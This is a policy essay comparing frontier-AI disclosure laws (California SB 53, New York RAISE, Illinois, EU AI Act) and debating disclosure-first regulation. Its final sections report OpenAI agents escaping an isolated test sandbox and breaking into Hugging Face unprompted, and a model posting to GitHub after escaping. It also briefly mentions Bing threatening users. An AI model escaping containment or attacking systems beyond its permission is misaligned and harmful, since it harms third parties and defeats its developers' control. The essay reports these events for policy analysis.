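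The Act also contains a binding but loosely worded safety rule. Developers of these models must test them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. A company that truthfully disclosed a serious risk and did nothing about it would break the European act, but could comply with California's if it had promised nothing more in its framework. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model's sale or order its recall.

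The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Signing is voluntary, and Meta announced that it wouldn't sign, but companies that don't sign still have the legal duties and must show compliance in some other way. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a detailed report on each model. The public may get only summaries, so Europe relies more on a regulator, and less on journalists and researchers, to read the documents. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, from two days for a severe disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, is five days, even if nobody is injured.

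The table sets out the main differences.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ for the main safety duties |
| Revenue threshold for main duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
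| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Outside assessment | Developer describes its approach | Developer describes its approach | Annual audit of compliance | Code normally requires outside evaluators |
| Duty to reduce risks | Only as the developer's framework promises | Only as the developer's framework promises | Only as the developer's framework promises | Yes |
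| AI-specific whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes | General EU whistleblower law applies |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

In December 2026, only the Californian and European duties are in force. In Europe, developers still have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. New York's act and the first parts of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the Illinois audits do not begin until 2028, and in the Senate's version the duty to publish a framework also begins that year.

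A fine of three per cent of Larkfield's turnover would be $60 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. A $1 million fine is unlikely to influence a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model, so the American laws depend mainly on companies' wish to protect their reputations and avoid a public lawsuit.

### How far a state can compel disclosure

Even a law that only requires disclosure can be challenged under the US Constitution. The main test so far concerns a different Californian law, AB 2013, which has required developers of generative AI to post summaries of their training data since 1 January 2026. The summaries cover, among other things, where the datasets came from, roughly how large they are, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted work. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the law on 29 December 2025, according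 to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). It has a commercial interest in keeping rivals from learning what it trains its Grok models on.

One of xAI's arguments rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. Publishing a trade secret destroys it, so forcing a company to publish one can amount to taking it. The strength of the company's claim depends largely on what it could reasonably expect. Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had a strong claim over data it had submitted under a legal promise of confidentiality, but a weak one over data it had submitted when the law already allowed disclosure. Timing therefore matters for AB 2013 because, as Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* points out, the law also covers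 systems that companies released before it existed.

xAI also argues that the law compels it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and that its wording is too vague. Courts are fairly tolerant of laws that make a business state plain facts about its product. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can generally require "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures if they are reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not unduly burdensome. Judges are much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against part of a Californian law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

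In March 2026 District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while xAI's case continued, because the company hadn't shown that it was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that the order criticised xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI hadn't explained what was distinctive about its own datasets. Mondaq notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries, which probably weakened xAI's case. But the judge didn't rule that the law was constitutional, and xAI could return with better evidence.

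xAI appealed. California told the Ninth Circuit that the law advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief in July arguing that the public needs such laws because large technology companies control the information about how their systems work (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)). The judges heard the appeal on 18 November and hadn't published a decision ten days later, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported.

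SB 53 looks less vulnerable than AB 2013 to a trade-secret challenge, because it lets developers redact trade secrets, but it may be more vulnerable to a compelled-speech challenge. AB 2013 requires facts such as the size of a dataset, whereas SB 53 requires a company to judge whether its model could contribute to a catastrophe, a subject on which experts disagree. The state's best reply is that SB 53 leaves the conclusion to the developer, which can say that catastrophic risk is negligible if it believes this and has reasonable grounds. Legislators who want better evidence seem to face a trade-off, because the more precisely a law specifies what a company must conclude about its own risks, the easier the law may be to challenge as compelled opinion. Requiring specific test results would probably be safer, since those are closer to fact, and legislators would also learn more from them.

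## Whether disclosure should come before binding safety rules

California nearly adopted binding safety rules and disclosure duties together. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that contained both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53, also written by Wiener, exactly a year later.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million worth of computing to train, along with expensive modifications of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed protections against sophisticated hackers, the ability to shut the model down promptly, and a written safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the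 company was following it. The company would also have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol.

Under the bill's central rule, once a developer had built a model, it could not release the model, or use it internally for much beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". This term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model committing serious crimes with little human supervision. Other similarly serious harms counted, but harms from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not.

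Under the bill, courts would have decided whether a developer had taken reasonable care, partly by comparing its safety protocol with those of companies that had built similarly powerful models. The bill didn't list tests that a model had to pass.

Developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. The theft of a model's weights counted as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Larkfield, the imaginary company that could keep a theft quiet under SB 53, would probably have had to report it. The maximum penalty for a violation that caused harm or imminently threatened public safety was 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, rising to 30% for later violations. If that computing cost $200 million, the maximum would have been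 $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for later ones, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who criticised the veto in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, described the required safeguards as mostly having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That description fits much of the bill, but the ban on unreasonable risk went further, because the attorney general could have asked a court to stop the release of a dangerous model even if the developer had fully followed its own protocol.

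### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public, but he objected to the bill's approach. Because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, he thought it could give people "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. It would also have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. He wanted a solution informed by empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

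Most of these criticisms also apply to SB 53, which has the same computing threshold and takes no more account of where a model is used. The main difference was how much the law required. A governor could consistently accept a crude threshold in a law that requires documents and reject it in a law that can keep a product off the market. Politics mattered too. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reported that SB 1047 had alarmed prominent Californian politicians, including Nancy Pelosi, who were nervous about opposing the technology industry.

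Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, called the veto a dangerous gamble because catastrophic threats from AI might emerge quickly, according to a California State Senate press release. If he is right, a legislature may not have time to pass disclosure duties first and binding safety rules later.

### The expert report

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that leading AI experts would help the state (*Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, Los Angeles Times, 2024). The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Their findings appeared in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which neither supported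 nor opposed any particular bill.

Bommasani and colleagues took a broader view of what counts as evidence than the veto message might suggest. They argued that governments can rely on simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as well as harms that have already happened. For example, people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. They also found that evidence of AI models helping novices with weapons, and of models escaping human control, had grown since their draft in March. They still judged that evidence inconclusive and recommended laws that would produce more evidence.

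Their general approach was "trust but verify". Governments should use what developers know about their own models, since nobody else knows as much, and ensure that outsiders can check it. The fossil fuel industry shows why both parts matter. Exxon's researchers modelled global warming fairly accurately while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain. Independent assessors could have shown governments decades earlier what the research implied.

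Bommasani and colleagues therefore wanted outside evaluation alongside disclosure. Independent evaluators have no commercial ties to the developer, could number in the thousands, and have a much wider range of backgrounds than any company's staff. Many currently risk being banned from a company's products, or sued, for testing them without permission. The report recommended legal protection for this research, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

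SB 53 was already before the legislature when the report came out. According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, the final bill drew on the report's recommendations and turned companies' voluntary commitments into law. The law relies much more on "trust" than on "verify", since it requires no audit or outside evaluation. In the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the group's three leaders wrote only that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

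### Why start with disclosure

Supporters of disclosure argue that detailed rules for frontier AI would soon be out of date. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) warned that methods for evaluating models become outdated within months, while agreement on safety standards could take months to years. It proposed disclosure duties for the largest developers as an interim step.

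SB 1047's computing threshold illustrates the problem. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons through a question before answering it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that its smaller version, o1-mini, was almost certainly below the threshold, although it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Such models also do better when they run longer before answering, which a measure of training computation doesn't capture. Training computation is itself complicated to measure. Legislators would have to decide, for example, whether to count the operations a company uses to generate artificial training data, or those in a training run that fails and has to restart.

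This is good evidence against fixed computing thresholds, but SB 53 uses one too. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update its threshold every year by regulation, a job that SB 53 leaves to the legislature. SB 1047's central rule was a duty to avoid unreasonable risk, which didn't name a specific test that could go out of date. Such a duty can stay the same for decades while courts change their view of what is reasonable, as they do for cars and medicines.

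Companies can't be sure in advance what satisfies such a duty. If experts disagree about how to measure a danger, a judge has little basis for deciding whether a developer measured it properly. Disclosure could help, because published safety frameworks would let courts compare one company's practices with another's. This seems to me a better argument for starting with disclosure than the complaint about outdated rules, though it would also support enacting both duties together and letting the disclosures inform the first cases.

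Mistakes in disclosure rules also do less harm than mistakes in binding safety rules. If a registration rule covers the wrong company, that company fills in some unnecessary forms. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) regard this burden as practically negligible next to the possible harms. A mistaken ban on release could keep a useful model from millions of people. Bommasani and colleagues add that developers already produce much of the relevant information for their own purposes. They also think the industry's habits are so immature that governments can obtain much more openness before it seriously conflicts with security or trade secrets.

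People who disagree about the risks can still agree on disclosure. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, took different views of SB 1047. Two weeks after the veto they published a joint proposal, the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They wanted companies to:

- tell the public when a model under development first reaches a major new capability;
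- publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow;
- publish their safety cases, meaning their arguments for why a model won't cause a catastrophe, with redactions where necessary;
- protect whistleblowers, using SB 1047's provisions as a starting point.

No official would have to approve the safety cases. Ball and Kokotajlo reasoned that the public can't sensibly decide whether to regulate AI if it doesn't know what companies are building. An uninformed public might demand harmful laws or fail to demand necessary ones. People who expect AI to matter about as much as word processing and people who expect it to surpass humans can both accept this, because both groups expect the evidence to prove them right.

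Their proposal would have given the public earlier warning than SB 53, which lets a developer wait until it releases the model.

A disclosure law also makes it harder for companies to go back on voluntary commitments. Anthropic argued that without one, developers could stop publishing their safety practices as models became more powerful, which is when the information would matter most. The law requires companies to keep publishing these practices, although they can still weaken the commitments they make in them.

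The remaining argument for starting with disclosure is that it keeps later choices open, since a legislature can easily add to a reporting duty or repeal it. But technologies can become harder to change in the meantime. Bommasani and colleagues describe how the internet's early protocols were designed for a small community of people who trusted one another. Researchers were writing about the security problems by the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student's program, meant only to count the machines on the network, spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10% of them within a day. The flaws persisted as the network became commercial. More disclosure would have done little, because experts already knew about the weaknesses and nobody had to fix them. The comparison with AI is imperfect, since AI companies replace their models far more often than engineers replace network protocols, but it shows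 that a well-documented problem can still become entrenched.

### Objections from people who want stronger rules

Publishing a plan doesn't make it adequate. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls SB 53 a good first step, but objects that it sets no minimum for what companies promise and doesn't itself require them to reduce the dangers they find. Newsom has conceded that the law "does a little, not enough".

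Supporters reply that publication puts pressure on companies with poor plans. Bommasani and colleagues expect a "race to the top" when the public can compare safety practices and independent bodies have verified them. Anthropic likewise thinks disclosure would help people distinguish responsible developers from irresponsible ones. The argument is plausible for companies that sell to banks and hospitals, which have reason to read safety documents, but less convincing for a developer whose customers mostly care about price. The race to the top also depends on verification that SB 53 doesn't provide.

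Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants federal experts to have legal authority to respond to an emergency. Suppose an official reads a report that makes a catastrophe look likely within days. Under a law that only requires disclosure, the official can pass on the warning but can't order the company to do anything. Better reports wouldn't solve this problem, because someone must already have the power to act when the report arrives.

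**Demanding evidence can become an excuse for permanent delay.** Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell describe how industries resisted regulation of tobacco, acid rain and fossil fuels by insisting the science was unsettled. S. J. Green, a head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign of denial, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay". To show how similar the arguments can sound, Casper and colleagues print three unattributed quotations and ask readers to guess their origins. The quotations come from a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco, a 1990 paper opposing climate action, and a letter by members of Congress opposing SB 1047.

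The resemblance doesn't prove that the opponents of SB 1047 were wrong, since people also ask for more evidence when the evidence is weak. Bommasani and colleagues, who draw on the same tobacco and oil cases, say they aren't attributing those industries' motives to AI companies. Casper and colleagues make a stronger point about where the evidence comes from. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of what had gone wrong. A legislature that waits for evidence is therefore often waiting for companies to volunteer information that would embarrass them. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches had made engineers less attentive to warnings.

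Casper and colleagues accept much of the case for starting with disclosure. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it and includes most disclosure duties. They think limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation, but that it is a reason to adopt process regulation now. They list 15 measures that governments could adopt without first agreeing on which risks are real, including registering models, documenting shutdown procedures and requiring independent risk assessments.

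Their answer addresses delay in passing the first law but not the second. Anthropic's proposal says disclosures could help policymakers decide whether further regulation is warranted, but not what evidence would be enough or when anyone should decide. Opponents of a second law could ask every year for another year of reports. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a concrete plan for analysing disclosures and basing decisions on them, which would reduce the risk of repeated delay, but SB 53 contains no such plan beyond its annual reports to the legislature.

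**A weak first law can block stronger ones.** In 1966 the first federal regulation of cigarettes required a single line on each packet, warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for this mild wording and fought a South Dakota bill that would have required a skull and crossbones. Bommasani and colleagues report that the weaker federal rules preempted stronger disclosure efforts by the states.

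The usual reply is that Congress can pass a disclosure law without preempting stricter state laws, and that one state's law can't restrict another's. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that SB 53 is much safer as a state law than it would be as a federal one, because California passes hundreds of bills a year and could amend it, while Congress can take years to update a statute even when almost everyone agrees.

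But a weak law can also limit how far other states go, because they copy it. In November 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation presented New York's RAISE Act as a stronger model. The version passed by New York's legislature required companies to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. In March 2026 an amendment replaced these requirements with California's approach, although no federal law forced New York to make the change. The Illinois audits show that copying doesn't always stop progress.

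### Objections from people who want lighter rules

**Existing liability law is enough.** If a company carelessly causes harm, its victims can generally sue, and the fear of lawsuits gives it a reason to be careful. Courts can also adapt a general duty of care to a new technology without waiting for legislators to understand it. Ball's draft federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, declares that liability law suits AI better than fixed regulations or licences.

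The tobacco cases suggest how long liability can take. Strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, but the states and the tobacco companies did not reach their major settlement until 1998. By then, a great many smokers had died. The companies had to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues describe litigation as inherently "reactive and piecemeal". After the internet incident of 1988, a court convicted the student responsible, but the network's weaknesses remained.

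Liability can also discourage companies from investigating dangers. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that if an engineer describes a design flaw in an email, an opposing lawyer may later show it to a jury. A company that follows this advice will keep fewer records of its risks. A disclosure duty changes that incentive by requiring the records anyway, and those records then help courts decide who was careless. Ball evidently sees value in combining liability with disclosure, since the same draft statute requires large developers to publish safety frameworks.

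Revenue thresholds may not spare small firms. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, notes that startups dispute Amodei's claim that these exemptions protect them, but the article doesn't name a startup or describe what compliance cost it. Costs could plausibly spread if a large developer asked the businesses that build on its model to supply information for its own reports, which a small business would find harder than a large one.

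The direct burden falls on very few companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A company that can afford this is not small, even if it is much smaller than Google. Bommasani and colleagues worry instead that thresholds based on company size will miss small developers with influential models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. Raising the revenue threshold to protect startups would miss more of these developers.

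**Disclosure helps rivals and attackers.** Publishing a detailed account of how a model could help someone make a weapon would be dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues suggest publishing general descriptions of risks and reporting specific vulnerabilities first to the companies that can fix them. Developers could give commercially sensitive information only to the government, if it can keep the information secure. Ball and Kokotajlo would have companies disclose that a model had gained a capability without revealing how, and would let a federal institute announce it without naming the company.

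These precautions don't fully remove the problem. Merely learning that a capability is achievable can help a rival, which then knows that the research is worth paying for. Every redaction also makes a document less useful to outside researchers, who may be best placed to notice an error in it. The objection is therefore a good reason to send some information only to officials, if they have the expertise to understand it.

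### Disclosure as the end point

Some people support disclosure without expecting, or wanting, binding safety rules to follow soon. Ball's draft statute comes close to this position. It would leave harms mainly to the courts and require disclosure from any developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research over the previous three years. Its definition of a critical safety incident is broader than California's and includes the theft of unreleased weights and a model reaching one of the company's own danger thresholds for the first time, whether or not anyone has been hurt. Companies would have to explain in their frameworks how they would report incidents.

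The draft would also stop states from imposing certain new obligations on AI developers during a three-year "learning period." The blocked obligations include disclosure mandates but not rules against catastrophic risk. Read literally, the draft could prevent a state from improving on the federal disclosures while leaving it free to ban a dangerous release. Since the restriction expires, Ball's version of the end point can at least be revised.

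The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, praises SB 53 in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* for responding to demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. It accepts that the reports SB 53 requires might help legislators refine the law, but worries that they could become a formality, especially the internal-use summaries, which are due even when nothing has changed. It warns that legislators might turn to heavier regulation if that happened. So people who want the law to stop at disclosure also have a reason to make disclosure work.

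The Reason Foundation points out that algorithms often become twice as efficient every 16 months. At that rate, a company could match a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in September 2025 with a quarter as many by May 2028. The newer model would fall below SB 53's current threshold.

Frazier favours laws that expire unless legislators renew them, and would reserve regulatory intervention for "proven, empirical risks at the frontier". If "proven" means the harm has already happened, regulators could not act to prevent a first catastrophe. If laboratory tests that show a dangerous capability count as proof, Frazier's position is fairly close to Amodei's.

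The argument about rapid change supports these writers more than it supports Amodei. If rapid change is a reason not to write detailed rules, it will remain one for as long as AI keeps changing fast, however much legislators learn from disclosures. Anyone who wants binding rules to follow disclosure has to explain why those rules won't go out of date too. One answer is that legislators might by then understand certain dangers, such as AI help with biological weapons, well enough to write rules about outcomes instead of particular tests. Another is that an agency could revise the details.

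### Which objections concern the order

California could answer most complaints about unverified claims and outdated definitions by amending SB 53 to require annual audits, cover the theft of model weights and let an agency update the computing threshold. The state would still be starting with disclosure. Legislators can likewise address the worries of startups and security experts by changing who has to report or who can read the reports. These disagreements are all about how strong or well designed the first step should be.

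Calvin's warning about speed would still apply after the amendment, because even excellent reports don't help if severe harm occurs before the second law passes. The need for emergency powers would also remain, as would the fear that opponents will keep asking for more evidence. The ceiling objection depends on the law's details. A federal law that blocked stronger state rules would make the second step harder, while a state law with no such effect would leave it possible, although New York's experience shows that a cautious legislature may still stop at disclosure. Those who favour disclosure as the end point also object to the order, but because they doubt that the second step is needed.

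The case for waiting is strongest for detailed technical rules, such as a required test of whether a model can help with biological weapons. Legislators need measurements to write these rules well, and developers hold most of the measurements. The case is weaker for an emergency power to halt a dangerous release, or for a general duty not to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk, because neither requires legislators to know in advance which danger will appear. Officials could misuse an emergency power, and a vague duty might make companies hold back useful models. But SB 1047 combined a general duty of this kind with disclosure, and both houses of California's legislature passed it.

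## What disclosure has and has not revealed

Waiting for evidence makes sense only if disclosure duties produce it. California's act has applied for just eleven months, so this section starts with a disclosure law that has a much longer record.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate gas that killed thousands of people. A subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company, owned the plant. The following August, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia sent more than a hundred people to hospital. Americans who lived beside such plants usually could not find out which chemicals were inside. Congress responded in 1986 with a right-to-know law that created the Toxics Release Inventory.

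The Inventory is almost purely a disclosure duty. Factories that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year how many pounds of it they released into the air, water and ground. The EPA publishes the figures for each factory. The law doesn't limit releases, so a factory complies with it by reporting accurately, however much it releases.

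The first figures in the US Toxics Release Inventory covered 1987, and the EPA published them nationally in 1989. Some companies reacted before the public did. In 1988 Monsanto's chief executive promised to cut the company's toxic air emissions by 90%. The economist James Hamilton, in *Pollution as News* (1995), found that companies in the data lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the data came out. Over the next decade, reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by nearly half.

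Researchers dispute how much of that fall was real. The law lets factories estimate their releases, so a new estimation method can lower the reported figure even if actual releases stay the same. Natan and Miller, in *Are Toxics Release Inventory Reductions Real?* (1998), traced some of the largest reductions to such changes. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared companies' reports with readings from EPA air monitors and found that large reported drops didn't always match drops in measured concentrations. Other environmental laws were also getting stricter at the time, so not all of the real improvement can be attributed to the Inventory.

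More important for the disclosure-first approach, the reporting duty helped produce a binding safety rule. According to the reports, American industry was putting more than two billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and members of Congress cited such totals when they tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. This was four years after Congress enacted the reporting duty and less than two years after the first national data. The data suited this purpose unusually well because every factory had to report the same chemicals in the same unit, whether or not the chemicals had hurt anyone.

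### Why people may not use what companies publish

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied 18 disclosure policies to find out why some changed behaviour and others didn't. In *Full Disclosure* (2007) they argue that disclosure works when the information becomes part of a decision people already make. A hygiene grade in a restaurant's window reaches diners as they choose where to eat. If they avoid restaurants with bad grades, the owners lose money and have a reason to clean their kitchens. The policy fails if diners ignore the grade or if owners don't realise that it is driving customers away.

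The evidence that restaurant hygiene grades reduce illness is weaker than it first appeared. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% after Los Angeles County introduced the grades in 1998. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the data and found no reliable effect. A salmonella outbreak before the grades were introduced had made the later figures look better by comparison.

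Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are more pessimistic, arguing in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure usually fails because people face far too many disclosures, can't understand most of them and don't want to make every decision like an expert. Their argument is convincing for mortgage forms and privacy policies. It applies less to AI safety frameworks, which the public doesn't need to read as long as a few competent people do. Disclosure then depends on whether those people can check the documents and get anybody to act on them.

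In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy: Three Disclosure Fallacies*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify three places where disclosure can go wrong. They write about training data, but their categories also fit safety disclosures.

- A **specification gap** exists when a law's required disclosures can't achieve its goal. A summary saying that a dataset contains personal information, for example, doesn't tell you whether it contains yours.
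- An **enforcement gap** exists when nobody ensures that companies disclose what they should, or checks that it's accurate.
- An **impact gap** exists when companies publish accurate information but neither they nor the public behave differently as a result.

American food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI transparency, illustrate the enforcement gap. In 1994, the US food regulator sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. Shen and colleagues report that the two responsible agencies later stopped random sampling, and that the regulator obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels between 1998 and 2008.

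A company may also do better by saying too little. A developer that reports training on copyrighted books helps the authors sue, while one that stays vague risks a much smaller penalty under the transparency law. The same calculation could discourage developers from describing a near miss frankly.

### What frontier developers have published

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, although the researchers also changed some of the indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies revealed least about their training data, the computing power they used and what happened after release.

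These scores describe the industry just before SB 53 took effect, and the act might not raise them much. It doesn't require companies to disclose training data or computing power, so a developer could comply fully and still score badly. Shen and colleagues add that the Index makes companies easy to compare, but that the benefit of a higher score on a particular indicator is often unclear. A legislator worried about biological weapons would learn more from one good test result than from a complete list of data suppliers.

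On safety, the large developers do publish the main documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on loss of control, security, input from outside experts, and how the company detects critical safety incidents and reports them externally. Such documents let outsiders notice when a company lowers its standards. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades nine AI companies twice a year, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models crossed certain danger thresholds, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. This gives legislators useful evidence of how long voluntary promises last under competition. It also illustrates the impact gap, since publicity didn't stop the four companies from going back on their promises.

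### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks had its first public test within six weeks of taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's safety framework, which meant it might help people cause significant harm by hacking.

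Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, describes the response of the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The group pointed out that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for models in this category, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. It said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

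OpenAI denied breaking the law. It argued that the framework required these safeguards only when a model combined high cyber ability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI's tests and its internal advisory group had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on indirect tests.

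The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already scored highest on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, by then at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding or penalty over the complaint is publicly known.

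Disclosure worked here up to a point. Because OpenAI had published both its promises and its safety report, a small group without inside access could compare them within days. But the documents weren't enough to settle the argument, because the evidence about autonomy consisted of OpenAI's own tests and judgments, and OpenAI was interpreting a rule it had written. An outside verifier with access to the model could at least have repeated the tests.

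OpenAI's position deserves some sympathy, because companies first wrote these frameworks as voluntary policies, and punishing every loosely worded sentence would encourage them to write vaguer ones. But Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from hacking. It was running the models as agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Agents escaped this environment and, though nobody had told them to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets.

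According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI has said it did not know it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face told the company about the attack, days later.

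Hugging Face made the first disclosure on 16 July, when it announced that an automated attacker had carried out more than 17,000 actions against its systems. On 20 July OpenAI disclosed a separate incident, in which an unreleased model had escaped from its test environment and posted to the software site GitHub. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

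The victim announced the attack and the developer identified the culprit, all within about a week. Neither announcement came from the state office that SB 53 had put in charge of incident reports.

### Whether SB 53 required a report

KQED concluded that the law didn't require OpenAI to report the attack, because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute's text, as AGORA reproduces it, mostly supports this conclusion but not all of the reasoning.

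Three of the act's four kinds of incident clearly don't fit the attack. Loss of control and theft of a model's weights count only if somebody is killed or injured, and nobody has reported any injuries, although OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents. Harm from a catastrophic risk is a closer match, since this was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and the models had evaded their developer's control. But on the natural reading, the attack would also have had to reach the act's thresholds for casualties or damage.

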